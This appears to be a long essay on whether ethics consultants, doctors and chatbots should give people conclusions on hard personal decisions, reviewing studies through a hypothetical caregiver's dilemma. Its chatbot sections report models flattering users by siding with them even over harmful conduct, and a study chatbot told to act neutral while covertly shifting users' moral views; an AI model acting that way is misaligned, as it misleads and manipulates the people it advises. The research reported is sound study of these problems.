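Hospital ethics consultants have argued for decades about whether to state a conclusion, and in the United States they commonly make recommendations. In the 2011 edition of its report on consultants' skills, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities rejects an "authoritarian" approach. It also rejects a "pure consensus" approach, in which the consultant only tries to get everyone to agree, because they might agree on something unethical or illegal. It favors facilitation, in which the consultant helps people reach agreement within a range of ethically acceptable options. The decision usually belongs to the patient, or to a surrogate if the patient can't decide.

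A facilitator can still state a conclusion in some cases. Gasparetto and colleagues report that the 2011 edition tells consultants to recommend against a clearly unethical plan, and to explain why the alternatives are wrong when only one option is acceptable. It also lets them make recommendations about the process, such as including another relative in the discussion. But it warns them against recommending one option when several are acceptable. The 1998 edition let consultants give a personal opinion in such cases, as long as they justified it and made clear that it was only theirs.

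Gasparetto and colleagues would let consultants do that again. They distinguish four things a consultant could be neutral about: the people involved, the arguments, the values at stake and the outcome. They want consultants to be fair to the people and open about the arguments, but not indifferent to values or outcomes. They prefer "advice" to "recommendation," which they think sounds like imposing a view. Aristotle wrote that people who doubt their ability to decide important questions call in others to help them deliberate, and his Greek word for these helpers suggests deliberating together. The consultant's advice should therefore come out of a discussion with everyone involved, who remain free to reject it. *Dealing with the Normative Dimension in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Reiter-Theil, 2009) also holds that consultants have to deal with the substance of moral conflicts as well as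 the technique of handling them.

Changing the word may make little difference to a frightened family, who could hear "advice" from a hospital official as an instruction. Gasparetto and colleagues also say that the consultant's primary responsibility is to the patient. That priority is reasonable in a hospital, but Ana's adviser can't adopt it, because Ana's back and livelihood matter as well as Rosa's care.

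Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, makes the more basic complaint that most American consultants practice "Conventional Ethics" rather than "Real Ethics." Conventional Ethics consists of whatever norms the law, hospital policy and professional consensus currently support, while Real Ethics is the attempt to find out what is morally right. As evidence, he quotes Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, two of the ASBH report's main authors, who wrote that consultants should usually ask who should be allowed to decide rather than which view is closest to the moral truth. Aulisio gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. The consultant needn't ask whether the patient's beliefs are true, because the patient has the right to refuse either way.

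But some people call a consultant because they want to do the right thing and don't know what it is. Shea describes a family who want to continue life support for a patient who will never regain consciousness, while the doctor wants to withdraw it under a hospital policy on futile treatment. The consultant can end the dispute by applying the policy. But the dispute is really about whether life without consciousness is worth prolonging, and nobody has discussed that with the family or the doctor. Shea thinks hospitals should at least tell people which kind of ethics they are getting.

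Shea also argues that a consultant can't avoid controversy by offering a range of options. The consultant Evan DeRenzo called the idea of a "most ethically justifiable" solution an insult to citizens of a pluralistic society, but she was willing to say which choices were permissible. Shea replies that she would need moral standards to do that too, and people disagree about those just as much.

This is a strong objection to anyone who claims that facilitation is neutral. It doesn't show that consultants would answer the deeper questions well, and Shea leaves defending a particular version of Real Ethics for another time. A consultant also has reasons for caution that a friend doesn't, because he speaks for an institution to people who can't easily leave. Asking who has the right to decide helps Ana only a little. Rosa has the right to refuse to enter the home and Ana has the right to refuse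 to resign, but if both refuse, Rosa will be alone for much of the day.

### Four ways to answer Ana

When the adviser knows the important facts and thinks one option is clearly better, he should state his conclusion and explain it, as he can now do with the trial stay. He should also tell Ana which parts rest on his own judgment about the promise. Stating a conclusion suits someone who has asked for an opinion and is stuck, or who has a reason to distrust her own judgment.

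A conditional conclusion is better when the answer depends on something that neither Ana nor the adviser knows yet. The adviser might say, "If Rosa agrees to the trial, take it. If she says she can't bear to leave her own home, try three months there first." Ana can act on this advice without coming back to him, and she can see why Rosa's answer matters. But she has to be able to check the conditions. A theory survey also gives conditional conclusions, such as "if utilitarianism is true, move her," but Ana can't settle whether utilitarianism is true by asking someone, as she can with Rosa's agreement to the trial.

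Sometimes an adviser can't say which option is best but is sure that some are bad. He can then rule those out. For example, he can advise Ana not to tell Rosa that a permanent move is for a few weeks, and not to resign before she has talked to Luis. The ASBH accepts this kind of advice even from a facilitator. It suits the choice between two good homes, as well as questions on which thoughtful people still disagree. But an adviser who rules out every option except his favorite has made a recommendation and should say so.

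Asking questions without giving an opinion makes sense early on, before the adviser knows enough to have one. It may also be right later if he has a stake in the answer, as Luis does, or if Ana has begun to hand him all her decisions, as Maria did with her husband. The questions have to be real. "Don't you think your mother would be safer there?" is a recommendation phrased as a question, so Ana can't easily challenge it. If she has answered everything he asked and still wants to know what he thinks, he should normally tell her.

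## What recommendations do for patients, families and clinicians

Ethics consultants at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, usually recommend an option only when asked, so their records show who wants a recommendation and when. In *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021) examined all 243 consultations there between September 2008 and December 2019. About four in five concerned the end of a patient's life, sometimes along with another question.

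### Who asked for a recommendation in Aachen

The consultants always began with facilitation, usually with one or two ethics committee members at the meeting. If that failed, the people involved could ask for a formal consultation, in which usually three to five committee members said what they thought was best. In urgent cases, the people involved could ask for a recommendation at the end of the first meeting. The consultants could also object without being asked if the people involved agreed on something clearly unethical, but in eleven years they never had to.

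For 236 of the consultations, the records show whether the consultants made a recommendation. The consultants made one in 131 of these (55.5%), always at someone's request. In the other 105, people had a moral problem serious enough to call in an ethicist but did not ask what the ethicist would do.

| Circumstances | Consultations that ended in a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A doctor requested the consultation | 120 of 194 (62%) |
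| Someone else requested it | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| No relatives came to the meeting | 72% |
| Relatives came | 47% |
| The ward had no ethics rounds | 92 of 145 (63%) |
| The ward had ethics rounds | 39 of 91 (43%) |

Doctors are used to asking a colleague from another specialty what to do and getting an answer. Schmitz and colleagues think this habit may explain the first difference, especially since many of Aachen's consultants are doctors themselves. Lack of time probably doesn't explain it, because urgent requests were not significantly more likely to end in a recommendation. Whether the patient had left a living will didn't seem to matter either, although one might expect people to want more guidance when they don't know what a patient would have chosen.

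Only 48% of consultations involving a personal conflict ended in a recommendation, and only one in eight did when the conflict was within the medical team, although people who disagree might be expected to want a referee. Critics argue that recommendations make one side look like the loser, which people who have to keep working together may want to avoid. If Ana and her brother Luis were quarrelling about who should look after Rosa, Luis might take "Ana should keep her job" as a verdict against him, however good the reasons were.

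The figures for relatives are harder to interpret. Consultants made a recommendation in 10 of the 59 cases handled through facilitated meetings with relatives, compared with 75 of the 83 formal consultations. But people often went on to a formal consultation because they wanted a recommendation, so the type of meeting doesn't explain why they wanted one. Perhaps families got what they needed from talking. Doctors may also have been reluctant to ask for advice in front of a family, and some relatives may not have realised they could ask.

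On wards with ethics rounds, the whole team regularly discusses the moral side of each patient's care, usually with an ethicist present. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the rounds give staff the confidence to decide more for themselves. That would serve the aim of having people rely less on advisers, and staff would have gained this confidence from discussing their own patients rather than from studying ethical theories. But intensive care teams had asked for the rounds, so they may already have been more confident than other teams.

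All of this evidence comes from one hospital, where doctors requested about 81% of the consultations, relatives requested 23 and patients requested one. The study is therefore better evidence of what doctors want when deciding about a patient than of what Ana wants when deciding about her mother. It also doesn't show whether the recommendations were good, and Schmitz and colleagues say that clients' wishes alone can't justify giving them.

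American consultants may have less opportunity to find out what people want, because nobody has to ask for a recommendation when a service always makes one. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* (Rasoal, Skovdahl and colleagues, 2017) cites a national survey in which 65% of US consultation services always made recommendations and 6% never did.

### Families deciding about life support

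In intensive care, a surrogate often has to decide whether doctors should continue life support for someone who can't speak. By 2009 several medical societies were advising doctors to recommend an option to surrogates, partly in the hope of relieving some of their guilt. White, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?*, asked surrogates whether they wanted doctors to make these recommendations.

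Researchers recruited 169 surrogates of critically ill patients at a San Francisco medical center and showed each of them two videos, in random order. In both, a doctor met the family of an imaginary patient who had a small chance of surviving and, if he survived, would probably be severely disabled and dependent on a ventilator. In one video, the doctor told the family to make the choice that fitted the patient's values and said only they could make it. In the other, he added his opinion that the patient probably wouldn't have wanted to continue. The videos were otherwise identical.

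Ninety-five surrogates (56%) preferred the doctor who gave his opinion, 70 (42%) preferred the one who didn't, and four found both equally acceptable. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so surrogates in general could be evenly split.

White and colleagues also interviewed the surrogates about their reasons. Medical Xpress' *Doctors' opinions not always welcome in life support decisions* (2009) reports that 51% of those who wanted a recommendation thought it was the doctor's role to give one, while 79% of those who didn't want one thought the doctor was overstepping. Surrogates also disagreed about whether a recommendation would help or harm their relationship with the doctor and their decision-making, and whether it would make the family regret the decision more or less years later.

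The share of families who don't want advice may be lower than 42%, because the only recommendation they saw was to limit life support. A surrogate who hoped to continue may have disliked that recommendation rather than receiving one at all. A third video, in which the doctor recommended continuing, would have helped to separate these reasons. The doctor's opinion was also about what the patient would have wanted, which is a narrower question than Ana's. She can find out what Rosa wants by talking to her, but she would still have to decide how much to give up for it.

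The doctor who gave no opinion still told the family which consideration mattered most and left them to apply it. He didn't survey ethical theories either, and he gave the family much more guidance than the textbook gave Ana.

White and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask surrogates whether they want a recommendation. J. Randall Curtis, then president of the American Thoracic Society, said the results had changed his practice, because he had assumed nearly all families wanted one. He still suspected that withholding a recommendation from a family that wanted one did more harm than giving one to a family that didn't. He may well be right, but the surrogates were reacting to an imaginary case, so their answers can't show which mistake does more harm.

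### What later studies add

Doctors, like families, differ in how they approach recommendations. In *Recommendations to limit life support*, Brush, Rasinski and colleagues (2012) surveyed American critical care physicians about their own practice. According to Relias Media's *Do physicians give life support recommendations?*, 22% said they always gave surrogates a recommendation about limiting life support, and 11% said they rarely or never did. Whether a family receives a recommendation may therefore depend on which doctor is on duty.

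A more recent survey of 325 surrogates and 351 physicians, *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, found surrogates split again, with 44.3% preferring a shared decision and 44.0% preferring to take the lead themselves. Almost 88% of surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, but 76% of physicians rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. Physicians may underestimate surrogates, but if they are even partly right, many surrogates who want to take the lead understand less than they think. An adviser who leaves the conclusion to Ana should at least check that she understands the options.

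Families also have good reasons to be wary of doctors' conclusions. *Burying our mistakes*, an article about severe brain injury, says that a doctor's own beliefs and habits often strongly influence whether the doctor recommends ending treatment. A doctor who tells a family "he wouldn't have wanted this" may therefore be describing the doctor's own wishes instead of the patient's. The article also says that doctors tend to be too pessimistic about how patients will recover.

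But withholding a recommendation favors whatever happens by default. *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions* reports interviews with clinicians at three academic medical centers and identifies six approaches that doctors use to steer patients or surrogates towards limiting treatment. The clinicians felt they had to do this because American hospitals start, continue and escalate treatment by default. If a doctor only lays out the options, the ventilator stays on. Ana's default is to keep getting up at night and lifting Rosa despite her own injured back, and this continues while she reads about Kant.

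The surrogates in White's study had mentioned long-term regret, and a later study that White also worked on measured it. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (Andersen, Butler and colleagues, 2023) used interviews with 748 surrogates, six months after a relative had been in intensive care, to score their regret about life support decisions from 0 to 100. About 27% had no regret, 54% mild regret and 19% moderate to strong regret.

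Surrogates whose relative had died or become severely dependent scored about 10 points higher on regret than others, so regret is a poor measure of how well someone decided. If Rosa broke her hip in the second week of the trial stay, Ana would probably regret the decision even if it had been sound. Surrogates also had slightly more regret when a palliative care team had been involved, but the team's advice may not have caused it, because such teams may see the most painful cases.

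Andersen and colleagues didn't analyze whether doctors had made recommendations, so their results can't show whether recommendations spare families regret. They compared surrogates who received nurse-led family support with those who received usual care, and found no significant difference in regret. Other attempts to support families have had similar results. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes one program that improved families' ratings of how clinicians communicated but didn't reduce their emotional burden six months later. In another, palliative care specialists held meetings to inform and support relatives, but the meetings didn't reduce anxiety or depression and may have worsened symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

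### Schneiderman's trial

Most of these studies describe what people preferred or how they felt. To measure the effects of ethics consultations, researchers have to offer them to a randomly chosen group of patients and not to the rest. Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues published such a trial in 2003.

One study enrolled 551 adults in intensive care at seven American hospitals. In each case, a conflict over values had arisen or seemed likely to arise, such as whether to continue aggressive treatment or switch to comfort care. The researchers offered an ethics consultation in 278 cases and left the other 273 to usual care.

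The consultants explained the issues in plain language, using hospital policy, the law and published ethical statements. They covered the four topics that Jonsen and his co-authors recommend, then helped people work out where they agreed and disagreed. If everyone agreed on a plan, the consultants helped carry it out. Otherwise, they looked for a way to resolve the disagreement. So they worked from the details of each case, and they seem to have facilitated more than they recommended.

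The same proportion of patients died in both groups. Among patients who died before discharge, those in the consultation group spent nearly three fewer days in the hospital and one and a half fewer in intensive care. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and surrogates whom the researchers asked, 87% said the consultations had been helpful. According to Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, Schneiderman and his colleagues concluded that consultation had reduced treatment that was unlikely to help, without affecting mortality.

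Mortality was no higher in the consultation group, which counts against the suspicion that ethicists shorten hospital stays by persuading families to let patients die. It is less clear that the shorter stays were a benefit. Nobody knew in advance which patients would die, so people could call the extra days useless only afterwards, and a daughter who wanted three more days with her father might disagree even then.

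The trial also tested the consultation as a whole. Families in the consultation group had someone to explain things and bring everyone together, and either could have shortened the conflict. The results don't show whether consultants who reached a conclusion did better than those who didn't.

### What reviews of ethics consultation have found

Later reviewers have found little to add. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, looked for controlled studies in which ethics experts discussed an adult patient's care with staff and family. Its review, *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?*, found four randomized trials. The evidence was of very low certainty, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether these discussions reduced decisional conflict. They found no results on patients' quality of life, patients' involvement in the decision, or moral distress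 among staff.

Studies without a control group look more encouraging. *Outcomes of clinical ethics support near the end of life* reviews nine surveys and four interview-based studies, most of them positive. It also reports that the methods were often weak and that researchers often gave little justification for the outcomes they measured. People who agree to a consultation are likely to be polite about it when surveyed, which may make the results look better than they are.

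In a broader review, *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) found 48 studies, 27 of them from the United States. The studies differed in who the consultants were, what they did and how researchers judged the results. Few used a properly tested questionnaire. The most common outcomes, measured in 31 studies, were about quality, such as whether people were satisfied or found the service useful.

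Part of the problem is that people disagree about what an ethics consultation should achieve. Some critical care societies value consultation as a way to prevent inappropriate treatment, but Bell and colleagues point out that patients and families may not share clinicians' values, and that many in the field distrust measuring success by treatment avoided or money saved. Bell and colleagues think researchers could still agree on a few outcomes, such as whether a decision fits the patient's lasting values or avoids harms that patients and clinicians both want to avoid. Meanwhile, the rate of ethics consultation in American hospitals rose by 94% after 2000, without much more evidence about what it does for people.

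### Laying out the options without recommending one

The evidence on decision aids is far better. A decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that states the decision someone faces, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps her decide which of these matter most to her. It doesn't tell her what to choose, so if leaving the conclusion to the person were the main fault of theory surveys, decision aids should have it too.

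Cochrane's review *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, updated in 2024, combines 209 randomized trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, mostly about surgery, screening, genetic tests and long-term medication. Each compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean a general leaflet or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid compared with usual care | Certainty |
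|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | High |
| Informed choice that matches one's values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
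| Regret | No clear difference | High |

The figure for matching means that if 40 out of 100 people with usual care make an informed choice that fits what they care about, about 70 would with a decision aid. That is a large improvement, but only 21 of the 209 trials measured it. The 2017 version of the review found a larger effect, 2.06, from ten trials and with low certainty. The estimate has come down a little as the evidence has improved, which is common and no reason to dismiss the finding.

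Two of the results in the table come from the Decisional Conflict Scale, which measures only people's impressions of their own decisions. The gain in knowledge is more reassuring because it was measured with questions people could get wrong. Appointments lasted only about a minute and a half longer when doctors used a decision aid during them.

These trials show that people can benefit a great deal from help that stops short of a recommendation. They aren't evidence for theory surveys, though, because the help is about something else. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, a review that includes surrogates, says an aid must at least provide "information on the options and outcomes relevant to a person's health status." A survey tells Ana what utilitarians believe. A decision aid written for her would look more like this:

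| What might matter to you | Ana resigns and Rosa stays at home | Rosa tries the care home for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Who is there at night | Ana, every night | The home's staff |
| Company during the day | Ana, and a paid helper for 20 hours a week | Staff, other residents, and a paid companion for 20 hours a week |
| Ana's back | Lifting would probably make it worse | Staff do the lifting |
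| Ana's job | She gives it up | She keeps it |
| The promise | She keeps it | She breaks it, unless Rosa releases her |

Ana and Rosa might then use the aid to mark, separately, how much each row matters to them. If Rosa cares most about having company and Ana about her back, the trial looks better. If Rosa would give up almost anything to sleep in her own bed, they learn that the table is missing a row.

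This table would be much more useful to Ana than the textbook's paragraph, which she could use only after choosing an ethical theory. Every cell describes something that would happen to her or her mother, and she could check most of them with a phone call.

The table has a weakness that the textbook avoids. Ana rates how much the promise matters to her, as if it were a matter of taste, like wanting a garden. A daughter who didn't care about keeping her word could score the promise at zero and still count as having chosen well, like the son who picked the cheapest care home to protect his inheritance. The textbook at least treats the promise as something that might bind Ana whether or not she cares about it. The weakness matters less for someone deciding whether to have his own knee replaced.

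The trials also don't show whether people given decision aids would have done even better with a recommendation. They did better than people given a general leaflet or nothing, but nobody in the comparison groups had an adviser who knew their case well and gave them an opinion.

### The comparisons nobody has made

None of the studies described here compared outcomes for people given a theory survey with outcomes for people given advice about their own case. Nor did any randomly assign people with a real decision to hear the same facts with or without a recommendation. White and colleagues came closest by changing only the doctor's opinion, but they measured which video people liked. In Aachen, people chose whether to receive a recommendation, so any difference in outcomes might have come from the kind of people who asked for one.

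A useful trial wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could recruit several hundred people deciding about a parent's care and randomly assign each to one of three groups. The first would read a good theory survey written about their case, the second would get a table of their own options, like Ana's, and the third would get the same table with a recommendation and the reasons for it. Everyone should spend the same amount of time with an adviser, because extra attention could itself affect the results.

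The researchers could ask each person, before and after, to list what bears on the decision. The survey might well do best on this measure, since its defenders mostly claim that theories help people notice things. If people who read the survey listed the promise, their own health and the patients at work, while the others listed only the price of the home, that would count in the survey's favor. The researchers should also test whether people have their facts right, and check a month later who has decided.

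Judging whether people decided *well* would be harder. Independent readers could assess each decision without knowing which kind of help the person had received, though they would sometimes disagree about how much a promise should count. The researchers could also ask the parents. Patients in the intensive care studies were usually too ill to speak for themselves, but Rosa can say whether her daughter listened to her and whether she thinks the decision was fair.

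## What happens when people take dilemmas to a chatbot

Ana may not have an adviser, so at two in the morning, after getting Rosa back into bed, she might type her question into a chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, regularly ask them for personal advice.

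They also ran a randomized trial to find out how the advice affects people. They asked 2,302 UK residents to chat for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people then used through ChatGPT. Most participants discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

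About 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did almost 60% of the control group, which suggests that people say this fairly easily. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, so they weren't only following trivial tips.

Discussing a problem with a chatbot doesn't seem to have made people happier. Those who did so had lower well-being for a while afterwards, and in the long run they did no better than people who had talked about their hobbies. That doesn't show the advice was bad, since people can be sad about a sound decision.

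This trial also comes closest to comparing a theory survey with a conclusion. The researchers instructed the model to give some people actionable advice and others general advice, and found no reliable difference in how many followed it. But general career advice is still advice, not a survey of theories, and the instruction to give actionable advice only slightly increased the number of suggestions in each conversation. None of the chatbot studies described here gave one group a survey of theories and another a conclusion about the same problem.

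Giving the model a person's background details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose chatbot had this information also reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot lacked it. This mildly supports basing advice on particulars, although a questionnaire wouldn't have captured what Rosa saw in her sister's care home.

### The chatbot and the columnist

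Much of the early enthusiasm for moral advice from chatbots came from a different kind of study. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a column in the New York Times magazine. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues report that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, there were 900 raters, and an earlier study with the older GPT-4 had found no significant difference between its advice and Appiah's.

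The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that an online rater who reads an answer quickly may have trouble accepting something Appiah thought about for a long time. The raters also didn't have the problem themselves, so they couldn't notice that an answer had overlooked a brother with money to spare, and they never had to act on the advice. If a columnist told Ana she owed her mother an apology, a stranger might mark him down for harshness, although that could be the most useful line in the reply.

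Most later comparisons still rely on onlookers to judge the advice. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* ranked chatbot answers above the most popular advice on Reddit, including for warmth and effectiveness. *A moral Turing test* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of short justifications for moral and other choices, reports no overall preference between human-written and model-written justifications. These studies can show that people like reading chatbots' advice, but researchers would have to go back to the person who asked to learn whether it helped.

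### Advice with and without reasons

Reasons matter in the dispute about moral testimony because an adviser who gives them is supposed to leave Ana with more than his word to rely on. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether reasons make people more likely to accept a chatbot's advice. Their 1,269 participants read advice taken from answers that ChatGPT had generated in December 2022, then judged whether it would be right to push one person off a bridge to save five others from a trolley. Some read only the recommendation, while others also read an argument for it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a chatbot and others that it came from a moral adviser.

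People were no more likely to follow the advice when it came with an argument. This was true whether they were told the advice came from a moral adviser or a chatbot, so it isn't specific to chatbots. In *Justification optional*, Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an "easy way" to escape from a dilemma. They think the constant availability of chatbots makes the problem worse, and that people need some education in both ethics and technology to resist them.

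This is plausible, and it fits the relief that some families felt when a professional told them a nursing home had become inevitable. But Krügel and colleagues measured people's judgments, not their relief. The argument for saving five lives is also so obvious that stating it may have told people nothing new. Because everyone received advice, the experiment can't show what people would have thought without any.

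*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives some evidence that people do read the arguments. In one experiment, a chatbot defended its moral recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or obviously absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than giving no reasons did, but absurd reasons seemed to put them off. So people may check only that the advice isn't nonsense. If Ana does the same, she could accept a sensible argument for the trial stay without being able to explain it to Rosa, and a chatbot won't detect this unless it asks her.

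Explanations may matter more when the advice is strange. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people agreed with a group that was plainly wrong. The 165 participants saw moral dilemmas with answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. A chatbot that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. People who read that an obvious wrong is fine probably want to know why, but they may need less explanation in the trolley case, where both answers are familiar.

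Distrusting chatbots doesn't do much to stop people from being swayed by them, either. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than chatbots, but the two were equally persuasive in everyday dilemmas. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries also trusted human advisers more but still tended to move towards a machine's advice.

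A chatbot can also influence people without recommending anything. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how wrong various acts were, then discussed them with a chatbot. The researchers' instructions described it as a "dialogue coach with neutral position" but directed it to push each rating the other way. It asked people who judged an act leniently about harm and neglected alternatives, and people who judged it severely about motives and pressure. Their ratings moved, and the change was larger two weeks later. The study was small, and the researchers had designed the chatbot to persuade. Still, its bias lay in which questions it chose, since a fair-minded adviser could have asked any of them, just as one could raise any consideration in a theory survey.

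### Agreeing with the verdict or with the reasons

People can accept a chatbot's conclusion and dislike its reasons, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, investigated which matters more when people choose an adviser. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots. The researchers used each person's values to work out which option that person would probably favor and which reasons they would like.

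Suppose the questionnaire had shown that Ana cares more about looking after people close to her than about achievement. The researchers might then have counted resigning as her favored option, and she could have seen replies like these:

| The reply matches her | What Ana might read | How often participants chose this type |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | "Resign, because your mother needs you." | 31% |
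| Decision only | "Resign, because people will respect you for it." | 29% |
| Reasons only | "Keep your job, because you can't look after your mother well if you're exhausted." | 40% |

When asked which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar dilemma, participants preferred the one that started from what they cared about and reached the opposite conclusion. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives from advice as well as confirmation. This is encouraging for Ana's adviser, who also starts from Ana's concern for Rosa and recommends something Ana didn't expect.

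The preference faded when participants imagined using the same chatbots for new tasks, such as handling a quarrel. The chatbot that matched both their decision and their reasons then did slightly better than the one that matched only their reasons, but the difference was not reliable. Participants also became warier as the chatbot's role grew, refusing all three chatbots in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them.

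These results don't show whom people would rely on. The dilemmas weren't their own, and a person's questionnaire answers may not predict what she would decide. If a participant who valued her family would still have taken the promotion, the chatbot classed as disagreeing with her would in fact have agreed with her decision. Each reply argued confidently for one option, so participants couldn't choose a survey of ethical theories even if they would have liked one.

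### Answers that depend on the wording

If people often accept a conclusion without relying much on its reasons, the quality of that conclusion matters a great deal. At a minimum, it shouldn't change when someone rewords the question. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes four experiments in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models from that time. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did, and they tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that the same advice required a "yes."

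Such a model might answer no whether Ana asked "Should I move my mother into the home?" or "Should I keep my mother here?" If those were her only two options, the answers would be opposite advice about the same facts, and which one she got would depend on how she felt when she typed the question. The researchers found the same biases with dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", whereas people's answers stayed fairly stable.

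*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports tests of 16 models on 14 dilemmas, asking whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" do something. Four small models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% when it was "should not". The large commercial models were mostly steadier, though several still shifted a good deal. Versions that reason before answering also did better.

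Some of the apparent shift came from forcing the models to agree or disagree. When people read a sample of the full answers, they found that the simple count had overstated endorsement by 38%, partly because it couldn't record hedging. They also found that 13% of the answers gave reasons that contradicted their own verdict. Ana would have a warning if she read one of those answers closely, but the evidence on reasons suggests she might not.

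Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may be more consistent. Ana can easily check by asking the question both ways. If the answers are opposite, she shouldn't rely on either, though matching answers wouldn't prove that the advice was right.

### Taking the asker's side

A chatbot can also be consistently wrong by agreeing with whoever is typing. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which chatbots tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even those who described harmful or illegal behavior. "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong," said the lead researcher, Myra Cheng. Even one such conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict.

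This could hurt Ana. If she complained that her brother Luis had left her to do everything, a chatbot might agree and help her write an angry message, even though the adviser's plan depends on his help.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested at Google DeepMind whether training a model to argue better would make it judge better. They used Gemma, a small language model, and 156 dilemmas from classic novels, checking each dilemma with a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both duties. The model then argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. For each dilemma and framework, it wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it judged better argued.

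| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on a hard case when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever person is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the asker's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was firmer and more direct, but no better at moral judgment. It used "must" and "should" much more often and made fewer concessions under all five frameworks, but it didn't follow any of the theories more closely. When it argued as a Kantian, it even used less Kantian vocabulary.

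De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts uses premises that lead to one, and the easiest to find are those in the question. If Ana writes "I can't manage alone, so should I put Mum in the home?", such a model will tend to assume that she can't manage alone. The columnist Ashley Moyse accepted his reader's claims in the same way. A better adviser would ask Ana who else could help.

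The researchers trained one small model, once for each version of the experiment, and scored each fable against a single correct moral. Larger models may respond differently. But the result is a good reason not to treat a confident tone as evidence, and it casts some doubt on whether practice in arguing from theories is enough to improve judgment.

### Whether a chatbot should refuse to choose

Some researchers would prefer that chatbots give no conclusion in certain cases. *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, published by Harvard's ethics center in April 2026, describes a study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu. They gave four models several kinds of trade-offs, including "tragic" ones between two values that people regard as sacred, such as protecting workers and protecting the environment.

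The models rated these trade-offs as very difficult, then made the same choice almost every time, usually the one that put human safety first. Kidd compares them to a politician who pretends to agonize before doing something predictable. He worries that the show of difficulty makes people think the chatbot has deliberated carefully. The researchers say chatbots should explain the moral ambiguity of a tragic trade-off without recommending an option.

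Making the same choice every time doesn't prove that the difficulty is fake. A doctor may find it painful to tell families bad news and still do it every time, because she has good reasons. Elkins and Chun criticize models for giving different answers to the same question, so it would be unfair to also criticize them for giving the same one. The more worrying possibility is that the models apply a rule like "safety first" and ignore everything else. For Ana, that rule would settle the matter in favor of the care home before anyone asked Rosa what she wanted.

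Refusing to recommend wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. Ana's choice between her promise and her health might well count as tragic, so the chatbot would stop after explaining that both matter, much as the textbook did. Learning which facts could change the answer would help her more, and a chatbot can tell her that whether or not it recommends anything. Kidd also calls the models in the study outdated, so his criticism may not apply to current ones.

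### How MoReBench grades moral reasoning

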